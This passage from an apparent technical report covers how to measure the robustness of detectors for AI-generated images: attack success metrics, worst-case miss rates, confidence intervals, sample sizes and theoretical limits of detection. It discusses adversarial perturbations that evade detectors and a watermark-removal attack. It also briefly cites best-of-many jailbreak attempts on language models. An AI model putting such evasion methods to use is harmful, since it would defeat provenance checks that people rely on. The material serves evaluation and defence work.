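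Altering every image, including those already missed, creates a different ambiguity, because an alteration can turn a miss into a detection. In the small commercial test by Eddoubi and colleagues, Hive missed 20 of 50 synthetic images before the attack and 28 of the 50 altered versions. If all 20 original misses were also among the 28, an attacker free to submit either version would get 56% of the images through. If none were, the figure would be 96%. We can't tell from the two totals which figure is closer, so a tester should publish both verdicts for each image.

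In RAID, ASR means something else entirely:

ASR = 100 × (clean AUROC − AUROC under attack) / clean AUROC.

An ASR of 15% on this definition does not mean that 15% of the images escaped detection. At RAID's loosest limit, the detector AIDE had an ASR of only 35%, even though its AUROC had fallen from 0.78 to 0.50, which means its scores no longer separated altered synthetic images from altered photographs. The ASR also depends on the detector's starting AUROC. A detector that falls to 0.50 from 0.99 has an ASR of 49%, while one that falls to 0.50 from 0.70 has an ASR of 29%. Unlike a share of images, RAID's ASR can also be negative. One detector's AUROC rose slightly on images altered to fool another, which gave an ASR of −4.5%.

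*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) gives enough detail to compute several measures for the same test. It reports attacks on a CLIP-based detector that change only a band at the bottom of the image, using either one pattern for all images or a separate pattern for each. The third and fifth columns below follow from the published figures, assuming that images missed at first stay missed.

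| Attack | FNR | Initially detected images that escape | AUROC | Relative drop in AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | – | 0.996 | – | 97.0% |
| One pattern for all images | 34.5% | 31% | 0.923 | 7% | 82.5% |
| A pattern for each image | 78.0% | 77% | 0.705 | 29% | 88.5% |

With the separate patterns, more than three-quarters of the synthetic images go undetected, but the attack's success rate would be 29% by RAID's definition. The accuracy column is odd because accuracy is higher under the attack that causes more misses. The first two rows fit a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images and an FPR of 0.5%. An FNR of 78% on that test would mean an accuracy of about 61%, so the last row probably comes from a different mix of images or contains an error.

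### Attacks on one class of image or both

AUROC under attack also depends on whether the tester altered the real images. In the normal-curve example from the section on thresholds, the threshold is 2.33 for an FPR of 1%. Suppose an attack can move any image's score by 2 in the wrong direction.

| Images altered | Mean real score | Mean synthetic score | AUROC | FNR at the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
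| None | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 25% |
| Synthetic only | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 91% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 91% |

The attack is equally strong in the last two rows, and the same share of synthetic images escapes. AUROC drops much further in the last row because the real images' scores have risen above those of the synthetic images. RAID alters both real and synthetic images, which helps explain the AUROCs of 0.00 described in the first section.

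The study of reconstruction-based detectors by Demchenko and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, altered only the synthetic images. These came from Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the photographs from RAISE, the collection whose scenes the generators' prompts describe. The team resized everything to 512 by 512 pixels and tested three detectors that need no training:

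- AEROBLADE uses the reconstruction error directly, measuring with LPIPS how far the rebuilt image differs from the original.
- HFI makes the same measurement on a blurred copy and subtracts it, so that plain backgrounds, which are easy to rebuild, count for less.
- RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy, since rotation makes synthetic images harder to rebuild but hardly affects photographs.

Each detector used three autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and kept the lowest of the three errors.

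Both of the team's attacks try to raise that error. One pushes the image's compressed representation away from the original, and the other directly increases the measured difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second was clearly stronger. Under the first, HFI's AUROC with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder levelled off at about 0.4 once the limit passed 4 brightness steps out of 255. RDD was the most robust and AEROBLADE the least.

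Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, slightly improved detection of the attacked images, presumably because it damaged the changes made by the attack. Heavier compression cancelled that benefit. The team compressed both photographs and synthetic images. The samples are small, with about 100 images from each generator, but the falls in AUROC are large.

Comparing this study's AUROCs, about 0.5 at a limit of 3 or 4 steps, with RAID's zeros does not show that reconstruction-based detectors are more robust, partly because RAID's zeros come from a limit of 16 steps and partly because of the altered photographs. When the photographs are untouched, an AUROC of 0.5 is close to total failure. If altered synthetic images and photographs have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that flags 5% of photographs misses 95% of the synthetic images. When the scores of both classes move, the same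 AUROC can correspond to fewer misses. In the example above, shifting both means to 1.5 gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an FNR of 80% at the threshold for an FPR of 1%, compared with 99% if the synthetic images alone had moved to 0.

Demchenko and colleagues chose AUROC because their detectors come without a threshold and the scores vary between collections. However, their 100 unaltered photographs were just enough to set a threshold for an FPR of 1%.

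### Several attacks on the same images

With several attacks, a tester can report the average miss rate, the rate for the worst single attack, or the share of images that escape after at least one of them. Each describes a different attacker:

- The average fits someone who picks a method at random.
- The worst single attack fits someone who knows which method works best against this detector but can't check individual images.
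- The share that escape at least one attack, called the per-image worst case, fits someone who can check every version and publish one that passes.

Suppose three attacks each have a miss rate of 30%. The average and the highest single-attack rate are then both 30%. The per-image worst case, which counts an image as missed if it escapes detection under any attack, depends on how much the misses overlap. It is 30% if the same images escape under every attack, 90% if no image escapes under more than one, and 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, if the escapes are statistically independent. In general, it lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, capped at 100%. Calculating it requires verdicts on the same images under every attack.

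*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) lists UnivFD's accuracy under five earlier attacks, which corresponds to error rates of 27%, 58%, 61%, 72% and 79%. The average is 60%. Because the worst is 79%, the share of images that fool UnivFD after at least one attack is between 79% and 100%. These figures include errors other than misses, but miss rates can be bounded in the same way.

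The average is also easy to push down. If a detector has a clean FNR of zero, adding three useless attacks to the three above cuts the average from 30% to 15% without improving the detector. Extra attacks can never lower the per-image worst case, but they can raise it, so two tests are comparable only if they used the same attacks.

RAID allows a tester to compute the per-image worst case, since each of its synthetic images exists in nine altered versions plus the original.

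The most effective attack also varies between detectors. At RAID's loosest limit, the method designed to transfer between models had a slightly higher average success than the main method, 89.5% against 88.7% by the AUROC measure. But against one of the CLIP-based detectors it reached only 71%, while the main method reached 89%. A tester who uses only the attack with the highest average success across detectors may underestimate how badly a particular detector can fail.

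### The worst-type rule in biometric testing

Testers of fingerprint and face recognition face a similar counting problem, since people try to fool those systems with silicone masks, printed photographs and artificial fingerprints. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, is published as ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It calls a class of fakes made by one production method a species, and defines two error rates:

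- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentations of one species that the system accepts as genuine. It corresponds to the FNR for one type of attack.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the system wrongly flags. It corresponds to the FPR.

The standard gives an example of why APCER is calculated separately for each species. In a test with ten species, one system detects 90% of the fakes overall but misses every fake of the tenth species. Another detects 85% of the fakes in each species. The first system is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get through every time. The first system would be better only if something prevented attackers from using that species.

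The full text, reproduced in Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), a Czech adoption of the standard, requires the APCER of each species. It also recommends reporting the highest APCER among the species within a given attack potential, a rating of the effort and expertise that an attack takes, because an attacker will use the most effective fake within their means and may have fakes that the laboratory never tried. An attacker who chose fakes at random or for convenience would do less well. The standard also forbids combining APCER and BPCER into one figure such as their average, which would rule out balanced accuracy as a headline result.

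The gap between an average and a maximum can be very large. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One task was to detect people disguising their identity, and it used ten sets of attack images with between 105 and 6,473 images each. At a BPCER of 1%, the published APCERs for two of the algorithms give these summaries:

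| Algorithm | All images pooled | Average over the ten sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| kakao-001 | 13% | 20% | 82% |
| aware-002 | 48% | 44% | 80% |

The two algorithms have nearly the same maximum miss rate, with aware-002 slightly better. But kakao-001 had the lower miss rate on eight of the ten sets, often by a wide margin. On its best set it missed nothing, while aware-002 missed 65% of the same images. If attackers can use any of the methods, the maximum shows that neither algorithm is safe, but it gives an operator little help in choosing between them. This is a good reason to require the full list of miss rates and treat the maximum as a supplement.

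For synthetic images, an attack method at a stated limit can serve as a species, and the threat model can serve as the attack potential. The rules of reporting each type separately and taking the maximum over types still apply. Because every attack can be run on the same image file, testers can also report the per-image worst case. This is at least as high as the worst type's rate. A laboratory can't do the same with physical fakes, since a silicone mask and a printed photograph are different objects. The standard also warns that results on tested fakes don't show how well a system detects untested ones, and this applies to synthetic images too.

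### Several attempts

An attacker may also try the same attack more than once. If each try has a 10% chance of evading the detector, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the same 10% of images evade the detector on every try and the others never do, the miss rate after 20 tries is still 10%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines this problem in attempts to make language models produce harmful answers. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The paper therefore objects to comparing one method's best result out of 392 with another's single attempt. The same objection applies to comparing results from two papers on image detectors when one counts an attack as successful if any of many random starts succeeds and the other runs it once.

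The general case lies between the two extremes. Let pᵢ be the chance that image i escapes on a single try. The expected share of images that escape at least once in n tries is the average over images of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

For a given average pᵢ, this share is largest when every image has the same pᵢ. Extra tries add less the more pᵢ varies between images. The table compares three detectors that all miss 10% on the first try.

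| Chance of escape per try | Images that escape first time | Of those, escape again | Escape at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every image | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| 20% for half the images, zero for the rest | 10% | 20% | 49% |
| 100% for a tenth of the images, zero for the rest | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The third column is the basis for a check that needs few extra runs. A tester who finds that 100 of 1,000 images escape can run the attack again on those 100 alone. If about 10 escape again, the images are roughly equally vulnerable and repeated attempts will be dangerous, but if nearly all do, repetition adds little. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes a similar two-phase test, in which the evaluator retests every fake that succeeded once to find those that succeed repeatably. Under its strictest option, a second success is enough to count the fake as effective.

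The retest cannot give the 20-try rate exactly, because different mixtures of easy and hard images can produce the same figure. If the threat model allows 20 tries, the tester should run 20 on every image and count how many images escape at least once. The same data also give the rate for fewer tries. If an image escapes s times in n tries, the chance that a random selection of k of those tries includes at least one escape is

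1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Averaging this over the images gives a curve of the miss rate against the number of tries. Fitting the independent-tries formula to the first point of that curve and extending it would give 88% for all three detectors in the table.

The tester also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Most detectors are deterministic and give the same verdict when the same file is submitted twice, so a new attempt means a new file, such as another altered version or a fresh image generated from the same prompt. When the attempts are fresh images, the tester should count by prompt, because the attacker wants a convincing picture of some event and doesn't care which image provides it. The result is then the share of prompts for which at least one image escapes detection.

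The 20-try rate works well for an attacker who can query the detector, or a close copy, to find out in private which image passes. It is much less accurate for an attacker without that access, who might post all 20 images. At a miss rate of 10%, about 18 of them would be flagged, which could expose the account.

### Averaging over generators

Suppose a detector misses 2% of images from each of nine generators and 80% from a tenth. The average miss rate across the ten is 9.8%, but an attacker who can choose any of them can use the tenth and evade detection 80% of the time. An attacker with access only to the other nine would evade it 2% of the time.

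The average also changes with the weights. If the test contains 500 images from each of the nine easy generators and 100 from the hard one, the pooled FNR is 3.7%. If the hard generator produces 40% of the synthetic images that a platform receives, the FNR there is 33%. Weighting the generators equally at least keeps the number of test images per generator from affecting the average. If the operator knows the real traffic, weights based on it give the best estimate of ordinary misses, but attackers can use a different mix of generators.

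In the 2025 paper on the dual-domain attack, for example, UnivFD's accuracy on unattacked images ranges from 57.5% to 100% across 19 image sets. The paper reports an average of 80.2%, but the plain average of the 19 figures is 81.4%, so the reported average apparently gives some sets more weight, perhaps according to their size. The difference is small here, but readers can detect it only because the paper prints every set's result.

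A tester with several generators and attacks should report a table of miss rates with one row per generator and one column per attack, all measured at the same threshold. The highest cell is the miss rate for an attacker who can choose both the generator and the attack but doesn't check individual images. When cells contain few images, their miss rates are uncertain, and the highest of many uncertain rates tends to be too high by chance.

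### Inconclusive verdicts and failures

Some detectors may answer "inconclusive", and some fail to process a file at all. The tester can count an inconclusive verdict as a detection, count it as a miss, or leave the image out. Suppose an attack moves 40 of 100 synthetic images from "synthetic" to "inconclusive" and changes nothing else. The false negative rate rises by 40 percentage points if inconclusive verdicts count as misses, and stays the same if they count as detections. If the tester leaves those images out, the rate rises only if the detector missed some of the remaining images, because the same number of misses is divided by fewer images.

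| | Synthetic | Inconclusive | Real | FNR, inconclusive counted as detected | FNR, counted as missed | FNR, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| After | 20 | 70 | 10 | 10% | 80% | 33% |

The attack left the miss rate unchanged under the first count and doubled it under the second. The right choice depends on what happens to images the detector declines to classify. If a platform sends them to human reviewers, counting them as detected is reasonable. If it publishes them without a label, they are misses. Leaving them out of the count fits neither case, and it means a detector's score can improve when it declines difficult images.

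The rule for counting inconclusive results has to apply to real images too. A detector that flags 1 of 100 photographs and returns inconclusive results for another 20 has an FPR of 1% if the platform publishes inconclusive images, but 21% if it sends them to review. A tester who counts inconclusive synthetic images as detected while leaving inconclusive photographs out of the FPR makes the detector look better on both FNR and FPR. The tester should choose the rule before setting the threshold, because the rule affects which threshold gives the intended FPR.

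Processing failures need the same treatment. Ngan and colleagues counted every failure as a detected attack with the highest possible score, for genuine and fake images alike, because they considered failures suspicious. That policy suits a border gate, where a failed check can lead to an inspection, but not a website that publishes any image its detector cannot read, where an attacker could benefit from a file that makes the detector fail. ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires evaluators to define a non-response in advance, state when it counts as an error, and report its rate separately for each species and for genuine presentations. Readers can use those rates to recalculate the miss rate under a different policy.

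## Sample size and the uncertainty of a miss rate

In Guo and colleagues' test, Hive made no mistakes on 100 synthetic and 100 real images, but this does not show that its error rates are zero. A detector that misses 2% of synthetic images in the long run would still catch all of a random 100 about 13% of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates consistent with the measured rate. A method for computing 95% intervals is reliable if, over many repeated tests, about 95% of its intervals contain the true rate.

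### Intervals for a proportion

The simplest interval, called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured rate and n the number of images. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that it is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. For Hive's perfect score, it runs from 0% to 0%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the sampling error from each candidate true rate instead of from the measured one, and keeping the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measurement. With z = 1.96, the result is

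[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. If the detector missed x of n images, the upper limit is the true miss rate at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more misses would. Statistical software computes these limits as the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution and the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution.

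| Errors | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 28 of 50 | 42% to 70% | 42% to 69% | 41% to 70% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. But according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), they are wider than the best approximate intervals, so a tester needs more images to reach the same precision. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for an FNR. Clopper–Pearson suits claims that an error rate lies below some limit, such as a promised maximum FPR.

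### How many real images an FPR needs

When a test finds no errors in n images, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it comes from setting the chance of no errors, (1 − q)ⁿ for a true error rate q, equal to 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug regulators using it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of the two-sided intervals above.

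No false alarms in 1,000 real images therefore supports only an FPR below about 0.3%. A claim of 0.01% needs about 30,000 real images without a false alarm. One false alarm raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 images. The detector's true FPR must also be well below the claimed rate for it to have a fair chance of passing. With a true FPR of 0.01%, it would get through 30,000 images without a false alarm only 5% of the time, and with a true FPR of 0.001% it would do so 74% of the time.

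The uncertainty in the FNR also depends on the number of real images, which determines how precisely the tester knows the operating point. Suppose a threshold flags ten of 1,000 real images. The measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. In the normal-curve example, an FPR of 0.48% corresponds to a threshold of 2.59 and a clean FNR of 34%, while an FPR of 1.83% corresponds to a threshold of 2.09 and a clean FNR of 18%. Under attack, the corresponding FNRs are 72% and 54%. Testing more synthetic images does not narrow these ranges. With 10,000 real images and 100 false alarms, the clean FNR would lie between 23% and 28%.

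This uncertainty affects the claim that the miss rate corresponds to an FPR of 1%, but not the miss rate at the frozen threshold, which the tester measures directly on synthetic images. Comparisons between detectors depend on that claim, since a detector whose threshold happens to give an FPR of 1.8% will seem to miss fewer images than an identical one whose threshold gives 0.5%.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, present a detector that judges whether a person or an AI came up with a document's ideas. They set its thresholds on 80,000 human-written documents, 10,000 in each of eight formats such as news articles and personal blogs. They fit a threshold for a target false positive rate only if they expect at least 25 false positives at that rate. This allows targets down to about 0.03% on the full set and 0.25% on a single format.

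The number 25 is a reasonable convention. With 25 false alarms, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 35% below the measured value to 48% above it. With ten, it runs from 52% below to 83% above. The table compares the rule with two weaker requirements, the finite-sample rule from the calibration procedure and the rule of three.

| Target FPR | Real images for a finite threshold | Real images to support the claim, with no false alarms | Real images for 25 expected false alarms |
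|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 30,000 | 250,000 |

Few image tests would meet this standard at a strict FPR. The lowest FPR that each could support is 25 divided by its number of real images.

| Real images | Number | Lowest FPR under the 25 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demchenko and colleagues' photographs | 100 | 25% |
| Zhou and Wang's photographs | 800 | 3.1% |
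| One final NTIRE test set | about 1,250 | 2% |
| RAID | 4,800 | 0.5% |
| Chameleon | 14,863 | 0.17% |

The NTIRE dataset, with 108,750 real images, could support a threshold at an FPR of 0.1% but not 0.01%. Setting a separate threshold for each source of photographs requires the full number of real images from every source. Adding real images takes few resources compared with running attacks, which need computing time for every synthetic image, so a benchmark for strict FPRs should probably contain many more real images than synthetic ones.

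A large calibration set reduces only sampling error, so Rajendhran and colleagues also measure the FPR on the human-written documents in each test. At the threshold meant to give a 1% FPR, their detector flagged 0.01% of 10,000 older web pages but 4.8% of the 7,169 human-written documents in one benchmark. Sampling error on 7,169 documents is about half a percentage point, too small to explain the 4.8%. Nearly all the false alarms in that benchmark were on documents under 500 words, and the calibration set contained none that short.

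### Tied scores

A very low FPR can also be unattainable when many images share the same score. Suppose 0.5% of real images score exactly 1.000. A threshold of 1.000 gives an FPR of 0.5% and any higher threshold flags nothing, so no threshold gives an FPR of 0.1%. Software that draws the ROC curve as straight lines between points will still report a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, although a detector could reach that point only by choosing at random among the tied images.

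Ties often come from the way a detector stores its scores. Many neural networks compute an unbounded raw score and convert it to a value between 0 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, every raw score above about 17 becomes exactly 1. Saving the raw score usually prevents these ties. If a commercial service returns only two decimal places, the tester should report the FPR that the service can reach.

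### Images that are not independent

The intervals above assume that each image is an independent draw. Images made from one prompt usually aren't, because they share a subject and a composition, and a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Let r be the correlation between verdicts on two images from the same prompt. It is 0 if one verdict gives no information about the other, and 1 if the images always escape or get caught together. A tester can estimate it from the miss rate p and the share of pairs in which both images escape:

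r = (share of pairs that both escape − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If the detector misses 20% of images and both images escape in 12% of pairs, r is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5.

The design effect is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of the measured rate. With m images per group, it is

1 + (m − 1) × r.

Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. With four images per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 4,000 images are as informative as 1,600 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters in large groups. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), a correlation of only 0.05 within classes of 20 nearly doubles the number of students a trial needs.

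Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this on DROP, a language-model reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large when it accounted for shared passages as when it treated every question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Image tests with several images per prompt are grouped in the same way.

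Resampling, also called the bootstrap, accounts for grouping without an estimate of r:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some prompts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every image that belongs to each drawn prompt and compute the miss rate.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these miss rates as the interval.

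*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. If the claim is about the FNR at a given FPR, the tester should also resample the real images and recalculate the threshold each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty from calibrating it.

The bootstrap fails when there are no errors, because every resample also has none, so the interval has zero width. The tester can use the rule of three instead, with the number of independent images in place of n. If a test produced no false alarms on 1,000 photographs from 100 photographers, the upper limit lies between 0.3% and 3%, depending on how alike each photographer's pictures are.

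### Comparing two detectors on the same images

Two detectors tested on the same images tend to miss the same ones. Comparing their results image by image accounts for this overlap, so it can reveal differences that are not apparent from separate intervals. Suppose detector A misses 200 of 1,000 synthetic images and detector B misses 170. Both miss 150, A alone misses 50, and B alone misses 20. The difference is 3 percentage points, but treating the results as two separate samples gives an interval from −0.4 to 6.4, which includes zero.

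Only the 70 images on which the detectors disagree carry information about which one is better. If b images escape only A and c escape only B, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error here is 0.8 points and the 95% interval for the difference is 1.4 to 4.6 points, so B is better. McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. When images share prompts, the tester can resample prompts and recompute the difference each time.

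The same method can compare one detector before and after an attack, but only if the tester has both verdicts for each image. For example, in Eddoubi and colleagues' test, Hive missed 20 images before the attack and 28 after it. If it missed all of the original 20 again, eight verdicts changed, all in the attacker's favour, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it missed none of the original 20 again, 28 verdicts changed one way and 20 the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time, so the attack may have had no overall effect.

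Comparing many detectors also produces apparent differences by chance. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, so about five pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all fifteen were equally good. *evalci* offers Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows and applies to every pair, including those the tester leaves out of the report.

### Randomness in the attack

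Many attacks start from random points, so a second run on the same images gives a somewhat different miss rate. Miller separates the same two sources of variation for language models that answer a question differently each time. With K runs per image, the variance of the average miss rate is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance between images in their chance of escape and W is the average variance between runs on the same image. Extra runs reduce only W. If the chances of escape are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If each image either always escapes or never does, W is zero and repeating the attack adds nothing. In either case the tester should average the runs for each image before computing an interval, because 1,000 images attacked five times are not 5,000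 independent images.

This average applies to an attacker who tries once. The share of images that escape detection in at least one of several tries, covered in the previous section, is a different quantity with its own interval.

Universal patterns need more care because one random pattern affects every image. A weak pattern lowers the whole miss rate, and testing more images does not correct this. The tester has to compute several patterns and use the variation between them to estimate the uncertainty.

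### The number of generators

Images from one generator are related in the same way as images from one prompt, but the groups are much larger. The noise-based score that Zhou and Wang tested had an AUROC of 0.931 on BigGAN images and 0.408 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference between generators rather than from sampling error.

The detector in the earlier example misses 2% of images from nine generators and 80% from a tenth, with 500 images from each. A Wilson interval on all 5,000 images runs from 9.0% to 10.7%. But misses on images from the same generator have a correlation of about 0.6, so the design effect is about 310 and the 5,000 images give about as much information as 16 independent ones. Resampling whole generators gives an interval from 2% to 25%.

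More images from the same ten generators would hardly help. With G generators and m images from each, the number of independent images they are worth approaches

G / r

as m grows. For ten generators and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 17, however many images the tester makes. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore learn more about generators in general from 100 images each from 50 generators than from 500 each from ten.

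The right interval depends on the claim. If the report concerns only the ten generators in the test, the tester can treat them as fixed, resample prompts within each, and give a narrow interval. If it concerns future generators, the ten are a sample of them and the wide interval applies. Even that interval is somewhat optimistic, since resampling the ten can never produce a generator worse than the worst one tested. André and colleagues also found that intervals for averages that weight each group equally need more data to be reliable than intervals for pooled results.

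Future generators are not a random draw from past ones either. LTD did well on the older generators in AIGCDetectBench but failed almost completely on AIGI-26. Resampling the older generators would not have predicted that failure, though compression may explain part of it. The closest test of how a detector will handle the next generator is to leave the newest generators out of its training data and report their miss rates separately.

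## Guaranteed bounds on misses and the comparison with watermark detectors

A tested attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate. If the best attack in a test gets 30% of synthetic images past a detector, the worst-case rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Mathematical results can narrow that range. Some give a lower bound on the errors of every possible detector, and others give an upper bound on the misses of one detector, provided that the attacker changes the image by less than a stated amount.

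### A floor for every detector

The floor depends on how much the distributions of real and synthetic images overlap, which the total variation distance (TV) measures. TV is the largest possible difference between the probability that a synthetic image belongs to a given set of images and the probability that a real one does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

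At a fixed threshold, a detector flags one such collection. A synthetic image falls into it with probability TPR and a real image with probability FPR, so the gap between them cannot exceed TV:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

Since TPR = 1 − FNR, it follows that

FNR ≥ 1 − FPR − TV.

With a TV of 0.5 and an FPR of 1%, every detector misses at least 49% of synthetic images, however much data or computing power its developer had.

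The same inequality limits AUROC. The ROC curve cannot rise above the line TPR = FPR + TV, which cuts a triangle with sides of length 1 − TV off the top left corner of the plot. The remaining area is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Lowest possible FNR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0.99995 |

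Real detectors usually have an FNR above the floor. In the normal-curve example, the TV between the two sets of scores is 0.87 before the attack. At an FPR of 1%, this gives a floor of 12%, while the actual FNR is 25%. The attack lowers the TV to 0.68, which raises the floor to 31%, and the actual FNR rises to 63%. The floor always depends on the TV between real images and the synthetic images that the attacker submits.

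Nobody can calculate this floor for a real generator. If a detector misses 5% of synthetic images at an FPR of 1%, TV is at least 0.94. But no experiment can show that TV is small, because a better detector might tell apart real and synthetic images that existing detectors can't. The inequality therefore describes what would happen if generators became nearly perfect, but isn't evidence that they have.

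### The case that detection must fail, and the replies

The AUROC limit comes from work on text, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which also constructs a case where a detector reaches the limit exactly. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023), by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, extends the argument to images, with one theorem for watermarks and another for passive detectors.

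The watermark theorem concerns an attack that adds random noise to an image and then restores it with a diffusion model. The noise makes similar images harder to tell apart. If two images are a distance d apart and both receive noise of standard deviation σ, the TV between the results is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. Restoration cannot increase this TV, so the sum of FNR and FPR on the restored images is at least 1 minus the TV, where d is now the distance between the distributions of marked and unmarked images.

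The theorem guarantees much less damage than the attack caused. For the watermark RivaGAN, Saberi and colleagues measured an average distance of 4.19 between marked and unmarked versions of an image. At a moderate noise setting, that distance gives a guaranteed minimum combined error of under 1%, yet the attack cut the RivaGAN detector's AUROC to 0.62. The measured distance is only an upper limit on the distance in the theorem, so the true minimum may be higher, but much of the failure is probably specific to this detector. Tree-Ring, a watermark that changes images far more, kept an AUROC of 0.98 under the attack, and its guaranteed minimum error is practically zero.

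The passive theorem assumes a detector whose verdict rarely changes when someone adds random noise to its internal representation of an image. If the verdict stays the same 99% of the time, and real and synthetic images lie two noise standard deviations apart in that representation, AUROC cannot exceed 0.97. At one standard deviation, the limit is 0.83. When Saberi and colleagues trained detectors to withstand increasing amounts of this noise, AUROC fell. The test images were frames from face-swap videos, so they were partly edited rather than wholly synthetic. The paper's illustrations also show that tiny pixel changes can cause large changes in the representation, so a detector that is stable under internal noise may still be vulnerable to an attacker.

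The main reply also comes from research on text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the inequality but point out that it applies to a single sample, while a social media account posts many. As long as the two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of their samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. They find that the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV of single samples roughly quadruples it. For example, if the scores of single real and synthetic images follow two normal curves with a TV of 0.5, the FNR at an FPR of 1% is 84% for one image, but 2.6% for a detector that averages the scores of ten independent images from the same source.

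This helps a platform that is judging an account, but not a newsroom checking one picture. It also assumes that all the images come from the same kind of source, but an attacker can mix in photographs or open a new account for each fake.

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) argues that synthetic images can always be detected because a generator assigns its own images a higher likelihood than real images, by some positive margin. That margin is a hypothesis, and even a positive margin may be tiny. With a TV of 0.05, the FNR at an FPR of 1% is at least 94%. The experiments also show that the usable gap depends on whether the detector's operator has the model that made the fakes. The paper's detector hides part of an image and checks how well a generative model can fill it in. At the threshold that caught 95% of synthetic images, it wrongly flagged 11% of real images when it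 used the model that made the fakes, but 68% when the fakes came from DALL-E.

### A ceiling for one detector

Randomized smoothing turns an existing detector into one with a provable guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the tight version of the result for image classifiers. Applied to a detector, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
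2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Call the image synthetic if most copies are flagged.
4. Let p be the share of flagged copies, reduced slightly to allow for sampling error. If p is above one half, no change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can reverse the verdict.

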